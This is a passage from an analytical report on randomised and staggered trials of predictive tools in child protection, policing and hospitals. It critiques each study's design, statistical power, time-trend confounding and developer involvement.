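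The trials may also disagree less than they seem to. The Colorado trial found no significant change in removals, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a half, so the trial could have missed an increase in foster placements like the one in Northampton.

### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The model predicts removal because agencies record it reliably, whereas much abuse goes undetected. But removal is the agency's own decision. If staff removed children from poor families more readily than equally endangered children from richer families, a model trained on those decisions will tend to give poor children higher scores.

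Acting on the score can also make it look more accurate, as with the radiotherapy model. If supervisors remove more children when they see a score of 20, the model's predictions come true more often, whether or not those children needed to leave home. Northampton's increase in placements at the highest scores could therefore reflect better protection or a self-fulfilling prediction. The fall in later reports is some evidence for better protection, but it has the weakness already described.

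Researchers can use hospital records to check the score independently of the agency's decisions. In the Colorado comparison group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, so the score contains information about harm.

How far agencies should rely on the scores is disputed. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the scores predicted removals better than the teams' actual screening decisions did. They suggest agencies could consider screening in every high-scoring report unless the team gives a reason not to. But the teams were applying the law to a new allegation, not trying to predict removals, and the model does not use the allegation.

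The Colorado results give little support for a rule making investigations of high-scoring children compulsory. Among children who scored 20 but were screened out, the harm index was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the scores, but only 0.1 above when they could. Teams that saw the scores were already finding most of the high-scoring children who were in danger, so compulsory investigations would mostly have added families whose children were doing about as well as average. Grimon and Mills also estimate that choosing investigations by score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children, without a clear gain in safety. These estimates are imprecise, and the county never tested such a rule.

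### The developers' part in the evaluations

Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado tools, co-authored the morning-and-afternoon study. She also co-authored an evaluation of the Allegheny tool, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022). Agencies assess their own tools too. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reviews research on the county's tool and comparable ones.

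Developers are hard to exclude from a trial altogether, because they often control the scores and the software that hides them. In the large Colorado county, Vaithianathan's centre ran the randomisation and supplied the scores, while Grimon and Mills did the analysis. Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance, used hospital records that the developers did not have, and published the developers' coding errors in detail. None of the researchers behind the Douglas County transcripts helped to develop the tool.

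The morning-and-afternoon study has less of this separation. It reports small and fading effects, which a developer might have preferred to leave out, but its discussion is more favourable than its results. It says that the tool "improves overall decisions", although one of its tables links tool use with fewer later reports and another links it with more. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams used the tool (0.36%, or about 16 children) than when they did not (0.13%, or about 10 children). The groups differed in size, and teams chose when to use the tool. The figures cannot show whether the tool caused any removals, or whether those removals were justified.

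Independent researchers can make mistakes too. An early draft of the Colorado study found that teams given scores became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where workers did not use the tool. An earlier version also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups because of a software error. Once the error was corrected, the reductions were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

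### Rollouts that did not wait for the results

None of the three randomised trials found clear evidence that a tool harmed children. The Colorado result is fairly reassuring about common physical harm, since its confidence interval almost rules out an average increase in the hospital index. It is much less reassuring about unnecessary removals, which the trial was too small to measure well, and hospital records do not capture the distress of a needless investigation. The trial also lasted only 17 months, which is too short to show much about whether workers lose skill over several years.

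The studies exposed practical faults that an agency could fix without abandoning its tool. In both Colorado counties, reports that arrived in the evening often had no score by the time a team met, because the software calculated scores overnight from records copied at the end of the working day. The Douglas transcripts showed that workers needed better training on what the score included.

There is no sign that the main results of any of these studies stopped or delayed a rollout. In the western county, the tool was already in routine use, and the researchers used a software limit that nobody had designed as a test. In the large Colorado county, the trial ended in March 2022 and the tool became available for every newly reported child. The hospital records that Grimon and Mills used to look for harm run until June 2022, so the county extended the tool before the evidence on children's injuries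 was complete.

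## Controlled trials of crime prediction in policing

Police forces have also tested crime prediction in controlled studies, but the best-known ones ran between 2011 and early 2016, before police began using language models to draft reports. Studies in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia tested forecasts of where crime would happen, and one in Chicago evaluated a list of people.

### Places and people

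Place-based prediction ranks small areas by expected crime, while person-based prediction scores individuals by the chance that they will commit or suffer a crime. If a place forecast is wrong, officers waste time patrolling a quiet street and may stop people there for little reason. If an individual's score is wrong, it stays on their record, and any officer who looks up their name may see it.

Forecasts of where crime will occur are easier to test than lists of high-risk people, because a police force can choose at random each morning which map its patrols will follow. To test a list, it would have to leave some high-scoring people off at random, much as the Colorado county withheld some families' scores. Chicago's police were unwilling to do this.

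### Shreveport's two kinds of map

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) is a report by RAND, an American research institute, on what it calls the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. In 2012, the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive forecasts. The forecasts were maps that coloured in 400-foot-wide squares where a statistical model gave at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, but the control districts sent their patrols to clusters of recent crimes on an ordinary map. The trial therefore tested whether forecasts were better than the maps police already had.

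RAND found no statistical evidence that they were. The trial had three districts in each group, and crime counts varied widely from month to month, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The forecasts changed so little that the police needed to run the model only once a month, which suggests that an ordinary map might have picked out many of the same blocks.

The districts with forecasts also ran the programme differently from one another. Commanders were supposed to agree on a common strategy at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. Two districts under one commander spent 4,062 officer hours on the programme and used patrol cars that did not answer routine calls. The third spent 1,172 hours and used cars that also answered routine calls. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts that spent more hours fell by 35% compared with their controls,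 a statistically significant difference. The forecasts or the way those officers worked could explain the difference. It could also be chance, because RAND found it by splitting an already small trial into subgroups.

Monthly hours fell by more than 60% during the trial, and any sign of a benefit faded as well. The police extended the trial to use up leftover money, but had too few staff available to do much in the final months.

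### Better forecasts in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, reported more favourable results. Several of them had financial ties to PredPol, the company that sold the software. Their model, adapted from one for earthquake aftershocks, estimates the crime rate in each box on a map at time t:

rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

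Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, temporarily raises the rate, and ω sets how fast the rise fades. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers. A box can therefore rank highly because it has many burglaries every year or because it had two this week.

The software and a human crime analyst each picked twenty boxes, 150 metres square, for every shift. In three Los Angeles police divisions, officers received one of the two maps at random each day. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. This part of the study covered 510 days. In Kent, England, the researchers ran only a silent trial, which lasted 58 days.

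The software's boxes contained a larger share of crimes than the analysts' did. In the two Kent areas, 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes fell inside the software's boxes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst. In Los Angeles, the software's boxes contained 4.2% of crimes when officers were using them, and the analysts' contained 2.2%. But the analysts may have been a weak benchmark. In one silent comparison in Los Angeles, the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% of crimes, while a simple map of the previous week's crimes would have captured 2.9%.

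The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols using it cut crime by an average of 7.4%. Their estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Both estimates depend on how long officers spent in the boxes, which the researchers did not randomise. Officers went there when they had time to spare, so on a busy day they would tend to spend less time in the boxes and record more crime, even if the patrols had no effect on crime. This problem affects both kinds of map, so it does not explain the software's larger estimate, which may be due to chance.

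A direct comparison of the randomised days shows almost no difference in crime. The paper's tables imply about 7.8 crimes a day when officers used the software's maps (1,938 crimes in 249 days) and 7.9 when they used the analysts' (2,065 in 261 days). Those figures are compatible with a range from about 8% less crime with the software to 5% more. The design may have hidden some of the software's benefit. In one division, 97% of its boxes stayed the same from one day to the next, so if a patrol still deterred burglars the next day, it would also have reduced crime on an analyst day that followed.

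Both forces later dropped the software, Kent in 2018 and Los Angeles in 2020.

### Too few crimes to count in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) studied what officers should do with a crime forecast in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. Each day, a program called HunchLab picked three squares in every district, each slightly bigger than a city block. In one group, officers only heard about the squares at roll-call. Another group also assigned a marked patrol car to the squares, and a third used plain-clothes officers in an unmarked car. The control group got no forecasts. The trial targeted property crime for three months in 2015. The researchers then randomly reassigned the districts and targeted violent crime for another three months.

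A patrol car cannot stay inside a single block, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjoining squares.

| Patrol method | Property crime compared with control | 95% interval | Violent crime compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers told at roll-call | 11% higher | 57% lower to 175% higher | 56% higher |
| Marked car added | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car added | 13% higher | 57% lower to 184% higher | 4% higher |

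The confidence interval around the 31% fall with marked cars is wide enough to include no effect. The paper reports a two-tailed p-value of 0.208, but the interval implies one of about 0.4. The statistical evidence is about as strong for the 56% rise in violent crime when officers were only told about the squares, so anyone who accepts the fall should also take the rise seriously. Ratcliffe and colleagues know of no theory that would explain the rise, and they urge caution about both results.

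The trial had low statistical power because there was so little crime to prevent. Over 90 days of eight-hour shifts, the five control districts together recorded only 68 property crimes in the study areas, and at least 85% of the shifts had none. A 31% fall from 68 would be about 21 fewer crimes. In the other phase, the control districts recorded 24 violent crimes. The more precisely a program predicts where and when crime will happen, the fewer crimes there are to count in the area and period each forecast covers. Researchers can count crime over a larger area, but then most of the crimes they count happen where no extra officer went.

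The trial also had only five districts in each group. Property-crime counts in the control districts ranged from 8 to 22, so the result depended heavily on which districts got the marked cars. Based on the trial's margin of error, marked cars would have had to cut property crime by roughly three-quarters for the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A power calculation like those used in medicine would have shown this in advance.

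Even a clear success would not have shown that the software was worth buying, because the control districts had neither forecasts nor an extra car. A car sent to the blocks with the most crime the year before might have worked as well. HunchLab's developer sold it to ShotSpotter in 2018. By the time Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote their paper, they could no longer get the log files showing which data had mattered most in the forecasts.

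### Chicago's list of 426 people

The Chicago police introduced their Strategic Subjects List in March 2013, naming 426 people thought to be at high risk of gun violence. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind the list, which estimated a person's risk of being killed rather than of killing someone. It counted how many of the people arrested with that person had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims among the people arrested with those fellow arrestees.

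*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this pilot for RAND. Police headquarters had left district commanders to decide how to prevent the violence. The researchers watched commanders' presentations at performance meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts did little more than tell officers to make contact with the people on it.

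Saunders and colleagues had no randomised control group, so they compared the people on the list with others of similar age, arrest history and risk score. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting (p = 0.01), with nine arrests compared with five in the matched group. The Chicago police said this was because officers used the list of potential victims to look for possible suspects after a shooting.

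Nine arrests are not many, and the explanation may be incomplete. Headquarters chose the 426 using its own intelligence as well as the scores, so it may have favoured people whom officers already suspected, and who would have been arrested more often even if nobody had consulted the list. It is also unclear whether the extra arrests did harm, because the list may have helped police to catch the shooters or drawn suspicion onto innocent people.

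The list was meant to protect people at risk of being killed, but it included only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, yet more than 99% of them were not killed.

### From a short list to nearly 400,000 scores

The programme grew anyway. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), 399,412 people had a risk score by July 2018. The police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, even for minor non-violent offences, but did not score people who had been shot but never arrested.

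These totals exaggerate the growth somewhat, because the 426 were a short list for officers to act on. DNAinfo (2017), a local news site, reported that roughly 1,400 people scored at least 480 out of 500. That group is a closer comparison, and it is still more than three times as large as the short list.

The unplanned use that the pilot had exposed also spread. From March 2015, officers began mentioning scores in arrest reports. District commanders could use a score to help choose people for tougher prosecution. Someone the police contacted because of a score, under a programme meant to offer social services, could face harsher charges after a later arrest. Every sworn officer could look up scores, and the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office also received some, but senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

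Many users misunderstood the scores. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16% as members. The scores were also not updated from August 2016 to January 2019.

When RAND's results on Version 1 were published in 2016, the police said they were already using Version 5, though nobody had evaluated Versions 2 to 5. It was reasonable for the police to distinguish between the versions, because the newer ones used different data. The developers said that 29% of the 400 or so people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But a more accurate model does not stop an officer from treating a potential victim as a suspect, and may make the officer more confident in doing so.

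The police launched a sixth version in January 2019 and ended the programme on 1 November that year, more than three years after RAND's results appeared. The $3.8 million in federal grants that had paid for it had run out a month earlier. As late as January, the police had no plan for running the models without that money, and by August they had still not obtained the software from the institute that built it. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said the police should never have used the models, given years of public criticism and a study that found them ineffective. The timing suggests that the loss of funding influenced the decision to end the programme more than the study did.

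### What crime counts leave out

The three place-based trials judged patrols mainly by recorded crime, which does not change when an officer stops an innocent person. If each marked car in Philadelphia had made two needless stops per shift, five cars would have made 900 in 90 days, compared with perhaps 21 fewer crimes. The estimated fall in property crime would still have been 31%.

The Shreveport trial gives some idea of whom such patrols stop. In two districts, officers looked for people who were breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously, and in the third they also looked for truants. They asked most of these people for information about crime, but searched anyone with an outstanding warrant and, in the two busier districts, anyone with a serious record. RAND counts better community relations among the programme's successes, but a comparison of burglaries cannot show whether the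 people stopped would agree. In Los Angeles, the researchers decided that detailed logs of officers' activity were not feasible, so they measured the time officers spent in the boxes instead.

Crime counts can also hide unequal policing or make it look justified. Victims often report burglaries and car thefts regardless of where police patrol, which makes these crimes a reasonable choice for a trial. But police usually discover drug possession only by searching people. If they search more people in one neighbourhood, its recorded drug crime rises, and a model trained on those records will direct more patrols there.

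The fifth version of Chicago's scoring model used drug arrests to calculate scores. It also counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so people could keep a higher score even after a court cleared them. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, the demographic make-up of the people with scores matched that of arrests in the city. Any bias in whom officers arrested would therefore have affected who got a score.

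A trial could measure these harms if officers recorded every stop, the reason for it, what they found and the person's ethnicity. The Los Angeles design would suit this well because the same officers patrolled the same divisions with both kinds of map. If they stopped many more people on days when they used the software's maps, without finding more stolen goods or weapons, the extra stops would count against the software even if burglary fell.

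### DARAT, a British tool awaiting its trial

Two British forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, have been building a person-based tool called DARAT (Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool). After a domestic abuse report, it predicts whether the people involved will be involved in another within a year, and how serious it will be. A supervising officer would see the prediction when deciding how much protection the case needs. The forces' public record of the tool on the government's website dates from October 2022 and shows no later update. At that point DARAT was still in development, and no officer was using it to make decisions.

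The forces had tested DARAT only on past data. Officers currently rely on a 27-question form called DASH, which put 47% of cases in the right category of low, medium or high risk. An early version of DARAT got 67% right and was nearly three times as sensitive to the most serious outcomes, but it would still put one case in three in the wrong category. The comparison also favours DARAT, because the outcome categories were designed for it by its own developers, while DASH was not designed to make predictions. According to the record, much bias checking and testing remained before any trial.

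The developers acknowledge many risks, including automation bias. They also recognise that successful protection would distort the data used for retraining, but they call the usual remedy of not using the tool on some cases ethically complicated. The tool measures harm by crimes reported to the police, so a case will look low-risk in the records if the victim is afraid to call again.

The form that DARAT is meant to supplement is under review. In August 2025, the NPCC, which represents Britain's police chiefs, said a national centre would consider which risk assessment tools forces should use for domestic abuse.

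Randomised trials are possible in domestic abuse policing. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of video first response (VFR) to non-emergency domestic abuse calls* describes a project, completed in March 2025, that included a randomised trial of officers responding by video. The trial tested a way of responding to victims rather than a prediction. A trial of DARAT could similarly be limited to less urgent cases at first. Every victim would still get the existing assessment, and the trial would randomise only whether the supervising officer also sees DARAT's prediction.

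## Stepped-wedge and other randomised rollouts in healthcare

Hospitals have gone further than police forces in running rollouts as experiments. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site gets the tool, but in random order. The sites have to be put in some order anyway, so drawing lots takes little extra effort. *Role of recruitment bias in stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* (Yakimova, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PubMed search for the design returned 76 papers from 2016 and 229 from 2023. Services tend to choose it when policy, politics or ethics seem to require that every site gets the new treatment. Hospitals have also used it for language-model tools, including one that drafts clinical notes.

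### Four hospitals and five periods

In a small stepped wedge, four hospitals start without the tool, and one more switches over at the start of each later period.

| Hospital | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| B | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| C | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
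| D | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |
| Event rate in all four | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% |

The last row is an invented example in which the tool does nothing. The rate of serious complications falls by one percentage point per period in all four hospitals, perhaps because nurses are getting better training. The rate averages 7% across the ten hospital-periods with the tool and 9% across the ten without it. An evaluator who compared only these averages would credit the tool with preventing more than a fifth of complications, when the difference arises because most of the periods with the tool came later.

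Comparing each hospital with its own past makes the mistake worse. Hospital A's rate fell from 10% before the tool to an average of 7.5% afterwards. Hospital D's fell from an average of 8.5% to 6%. All four hospitals appear to improve by 2.5 percentage points.

The standard remedy is a statistical model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007. For hospital i in period j:

rate = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + error

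Here μ is the starting level. The site term αᵢ lets one hospital have consistently higher rates than another, perhaps because it treats sicker patients. The period term βⱼ lets the rate rise or fall in all hospitals together. X is 1 when the hospital has the tool and 0 when it does not, so θ is the effect of the tool.

Including the period term in the model removes the false benefit. In period 2, only hospital A has the tool, but all four hospitals have a rate of 9%. Rates are also equal between hospitals with and without the tool in periods 3 and 4. The model fits the table perfectly if β falls from 0 to −4 points over the five periods and θ is zero. If the tool prevented one complication per 100 patients, hospitals A and B would have a rate of 7% in period 3 while C and D had 8%, and θ would be −1.

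The basic model assumes that all the hospitals share the same trend. If hospital A hired more intensive-care nurses in period 2, the model's estimate of the tool's effect would include any benefit from the extra nurses. Drawing lots stops managers from putting the fastest-improving hospitals first, but with only four hospitals a coincidence can still distort the result. Four hospitals can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a test that compared the result with what every other order would have given could never produce a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 4%.

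The basic model also assumes that the tool takes full effect immediately and that the effect doesn't change. Alert fatigue would violate this assumption. An alert might help for two months and then lose its effect as nurses stopped responding, and a single θ would blend the effects from both periods.

### Prompts for conversations about dying

Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to twelve months, and most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of what they want. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to prompt more of these discussions at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. A model predicted each patient's chance of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians could see a list of up to six patients who had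 the highest predicted risk among those with appointments the following week. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded them to consider a "serious illness conversation", a structured talk about prognosis and priorities. They also got a weekly email comparing how many of these conversations they and their colleagues had held.

The researchers merged the two smallest clinics, which left eight groups. None had the new prompts for the first four weeks. Two randomly chosen groups then started every four weeks, so all eight had the prompts by the fifth period. The model ran silently at the clinics still waiting, so the researchers could identify high-risk patients the same way at every clinic.

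Clinicians held serious illness conversations at 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits without the prompts and 15.2% with them. The difference was 11.6 percentage points both before and after adjustment for clinic and period, so a general trend is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for clinic was still necessary because the clinics started at very different times. The gastrointestinal clinic, for example, supplied 5% of visits without the prompts and 20% of those with them. A later analysis of the same trial, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports a similar rise, from 3.4% to 13.5%.

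This is strong evidence that the package changed what clinicians did, but it is unclear how much the model contributed. Of the 632 conversations recorded with the prompts in place, 328 were with patients the model had not flagged. The emails may have made clinicians more willing to raise the subject with anyone, or the lists may have led them to think about prognosis more often.

A conversation is also only a proxy for better care. The later analysis found that fewer patients received cancer drugs near the end of life, but found no change in hospice enrolment or end-of-life intensive care. The original trial measured recorded conversations and care planning, so it could not show whether wrongly flagged patients found an unexpected talk about dying distressing.

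### A pneumonia tool introduced in a chosen order

ePNa is a program for emergency departments that recommends how to diagnose pneumonia, which antibiotics to give, and whether to send the patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. It relies heavily on written medical guidelines. Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, studied its introduction at 16 community hospitals run by Intermountain Healthcare in Utah. Six groups of neighbouring hospitals started at two-month intervals from December 2017.

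Despite the title, this was a staggered rollout, because the order was not random. An earlier study had found fewer deaths at hospitals with ePNa, and Intermountain had promised to give it to that study's comparison hospitals first. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that not randomising may have affected their results.

Thirty-day mortality among 6,848 patients was 8.6% before the tool was introduced and 4.8% afterwards. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds ratio for death was 0.62 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.79). Adjustment mattered because the later patients were healthier. Their median age was 63 instead of 68, and fewer had heart or kidney disease. Mortality predicted from the patients' condition alone fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, which accounts for more than a third of the observed drop.

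A shared trend could explain some of the rest. Dean and colleagues write that they included the scheduled implementation time to account for trends, but their published model has terms for before-and-after and season and none for calendar time. In the four-hospital example, a model of that kind produced the false 2.5-point benefit.

The researchers' other checks are more reassuring. If a steady trend were responsible for the apparent benefit, the benefit should shrink when they compare only the months close to each launch. In the invented example, it would fall from 2.5 points to one. For ePNa, the odds ratio barely changed, from 0.66 with twelve months on either side of the launch to 0.64 with six. A gradual improvement in care is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

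A change in who counted as a pneumonia patient is harder to rule out. The researchers found patients through discharge diagnoses and chest images, and ePNa helps doctors decide who has pneumonia. If ePNa led them to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would fall even if nobody's treatment improved. Yakimova and colleagues found that 35 of 64 stepped-wedge trials published in 2023 had a high risk of this general kind of bias, which includes faulty randomisation and differences between the people entering the study before and after the switch.

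The intensive care results also suggest that the mix of patients changed. The share of patients sent to intensive care fell from 13.5% to 6.1%, and their adjusted death rate fell from 15.0% to 7.4%. More selective admission alone should have left a sicker group in intensive care, with a higher death rate. Either the tool helped these patients greatly, or they were less ill in ways that the adjustment missed. The measured improvements in treatment were modest. Patients got their first antibiotic about eight and a half minutes sooner, and the share of prescriptions that followed the guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%.

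ePNa may also have harmed some patients. After it was introduced, hospitals sent home 46.9% of patients, up from 29.2%. The adjusted death rate among those sent home was 1.4% before and 2.0% after. Dean and colleagues call the increase in discharges safe because the rise in deaths was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.72 to 2.72, so the data are compatible with more than double the odds of death. Hospitals also sent home more of the patients for whom ePNa would have recommended admission, and 7.2% of that group died within 30 days. In a sample of 52 of these patients, doctors had opened the tool for only ten, and 20 patients had reportedly refused admission.

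Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, found only three such systems in clinical use, including ePNa, and rated the certainty of the evidence on deaths as low. That rating seems fair for ePNa, which probably helped, but a 38% reduction in the odds of death is too large to accept from this design.

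### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Korea

DeepCARS, made by the Korean company VUNO, uses pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate the risk that a ward patient's heart will stop within 24 hours. Researchers have tested it in increasingly rigorous studies, all of which VUNO employees co-wrote.

In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 2,906 admissions that triggered an alert at Inha University Hospital in 2023. They put an admission in the "guided" group if staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, and in the "usual care" group otherwise. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group.

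This comparison is weak evidence about the tool, because every patient in it had an alert and staff chose whom to act on. Timing also biases the comparison. A patient who has a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone has come, counts as usual care. Patients could enter the guided group only if they had no arrest before staff responded, so that group would look safer even if the responses did nothing.

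In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) analysed a staggered rollout at three smaller hospitals that had no emergency team for deteriorating patients. Over 164,761 admissions, the adjusted rate of ward cardiac arrests was 21% lower with the tool, and deaths in hospital were 15% lower.

The researchers left calendar year out of their main model because estimating its effect requires a period when some hospitals have the tool and others do not, and that period was short, from 2023 to February 2024. When they matched patients by hospital and year in a secondary analysis, the fall in cardiac arrests was no longer statistically significant (rate ratio 0.73, interval 0.40 to 1.32). A national disruption of Korean healthcare in 2024 also overlapped almost entirely with one hospital's months with the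 tool.

The main result also looks more precise than it should. There were 102 arrests without the tool and 108 with it, but there were more admissions with the tool. These counts alone give a rate ratio of 0.80 with an interval from about 0.61 to 1.05, which is compatible with no effect. The published interval runs from 0.65 to 0.96, and adjusting for patients' characteristics would not normally narrow it that much.

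The fall was also confined to arrests from which patients recovered well. Arrests that ended in death or severe disability occurred in about 9 per 10,000 admissions both with and without the tool (85 and 63 cases). The researchers suggest that the tool may have prevented the most reversible arrests. That is possible, but preventing those arrests saves fewer lives than one would expect from a 21% fall.

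A proper stepped-wedge trial, VITAL-MD, has now followed. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has the same layout as the table above, with four hospitals and five periods of 2.4 months. An independent statistician randomised the order in which the hospitals started using the system. Patients entered the trial from April 2025 to March 2026, and the first results are due in 2027. The planned model includes terms for hospital, time and treatment, and corrects for the small number of hospitals. VUNO hosts the database, but its staff cannot see outcomes until the researchers lock the data, and an outside firm does the analysis.

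VITAL-MD's main analysis covers only patients whose score passes the alert threshold at least once. Hospitals still waiting for the tool run it silently, so researchers can identify similar patients there. But once staff can see a score rising, they may treat the patient before it reaches the threshold. The main analysis then excludes that patient, and those who remain may be sicker. In the three smaller hospitals, the share of admissions with an alert fell from 1.9% before the launch to 1.3% after it, even though the later patients were slightly more ill on arrival. VITAL-MD will also analyse all ward patients, which avoids this problem but makes any benefit harder to detect.

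The trial may also be too small. Its planners assumed that 6.7% of patients above the threshold would have a cardiac arrest without the tool, and that the tool would cut this by 40%. At Inha, the rate in the usual care group was 2.07%. At that rate, the trial would need more than three times as many patients, by the standard formula. The true rate could be higher because each hospital sets its own threshold. Even so, a finding of no effect in 2027 would be weak evidence that the tool does not work.

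The protocol required that participating hospitals had never used DeepCARS, but Inha, the trial's sponsor and one of its four hospitals, trained its staff on the tool and ran it on its wards throughout 2023. If staff still remembered what they had learned during the trial's months without the tool, the trial would understate the effect of DeepCARS.

### Two trials that kept a control group

In a parallel-group trial, researchers randomly assign people or sites to two groups, one of which goes without the tool until the trial ends. Calendar time affects both groups equally, so the analysis does not depend on adjusting for time period.

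Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening randomised about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice. In the other, software scored the mammograms, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Using one reader instead of two risked missing cancers, so the researchers planned a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women. They decided in advance that the detection rate in the AI group had to be above three cancers per 1,000 women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

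The interim analysis could reveal a collapse in the number of cancers found at screening. It could not count the cancers that screening had missed, which appear as symptoms before a woman's next appointment. People had worried that dropping the second reader would lead to more of these. Gommers and colleagues reported the longer follow-up in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

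The TRICORDER trial tested an AI stethoscope that records heart sounds and an electrical trace for 15 seconds, then checks them for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 British general practices and gave 96 of them the device and training. After twelve months, these 96 practices had found no more heart failure than the others. The rate ratio was 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial nearly rules out an increase of 3% or more.

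Low use is a likely reason. The 96 practices had about 702,000 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with the device, or about 13 per clinician who used it. Even if every examination was of a different person, the device reached fewer than 2% of the patients.

Detection was higher among the patients whom clinicians examined with the stethoscope. But doctors are more likely to use a heart-failure detector when a patient is short of breath, so these patients would probably have had more diagnoses anyway. Before buying thousands of stethoscopes, a health service needs to know whether handing them out finds more disease, and in the randomised comparison it did not over the first year. At that point, 109 of the practices still did not have the device, so the service could learn from the result before equipping them. A stepped-wedge trial would have equipped all 205 practices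 by the end.

### A stepped rollout in an English police force

No stepped-wedge trial of an algorithm in policing or child protection appears to have been published, but police have used the design to evaluate training. *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a new two-day safety course for 1,843 officers in Avon and Somerset. Officers practised handling conflict in role plays of situations such as a street fight or a stop and search. About 35 officers took the course each week for 52 weeks.

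In an average week without the new training, 11.2% of officers used force at least once. The training reduced this by 1.2 percentage points (a relative fall of 10.9%) in a model that controlled for season and year, and by 0.9 points (8.0%) in a model with a separate term for every week of the study. Injuries to members of the public fell by about a third, with no significant change in injuries to officers.

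The order was not truly random here either, because officers took the course when their previous certificate was about to expire. The expiry date has little to do with how often someone uses force, and records from the 48 weeks before the trial showed only a very small difference between officers trained early and late. This makes the order more trustworthy than one chosen by managers. Full randomisation is also possible, since Sanders and colleagues cite an American stepped-wedge trial of de-escalation training that found less use of force and fewer injuries.

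An algorithm would be harder to introduce officer by officer. If a control room gets a new crime map or risk score, everyone on the shift may act on it, and officers still waiting for it will hear about it. The force would have to switch over whole stations or districts, which might leave it with eight steps instead of 52. A child-protection agency could do the same with its local offices, though an agency with only three would learn very little. Switching whole offices would avoid the problem in the large Colorado county, where the same team discussed some families with a score and others without one.

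### Committing to a rollout before the evidence is in

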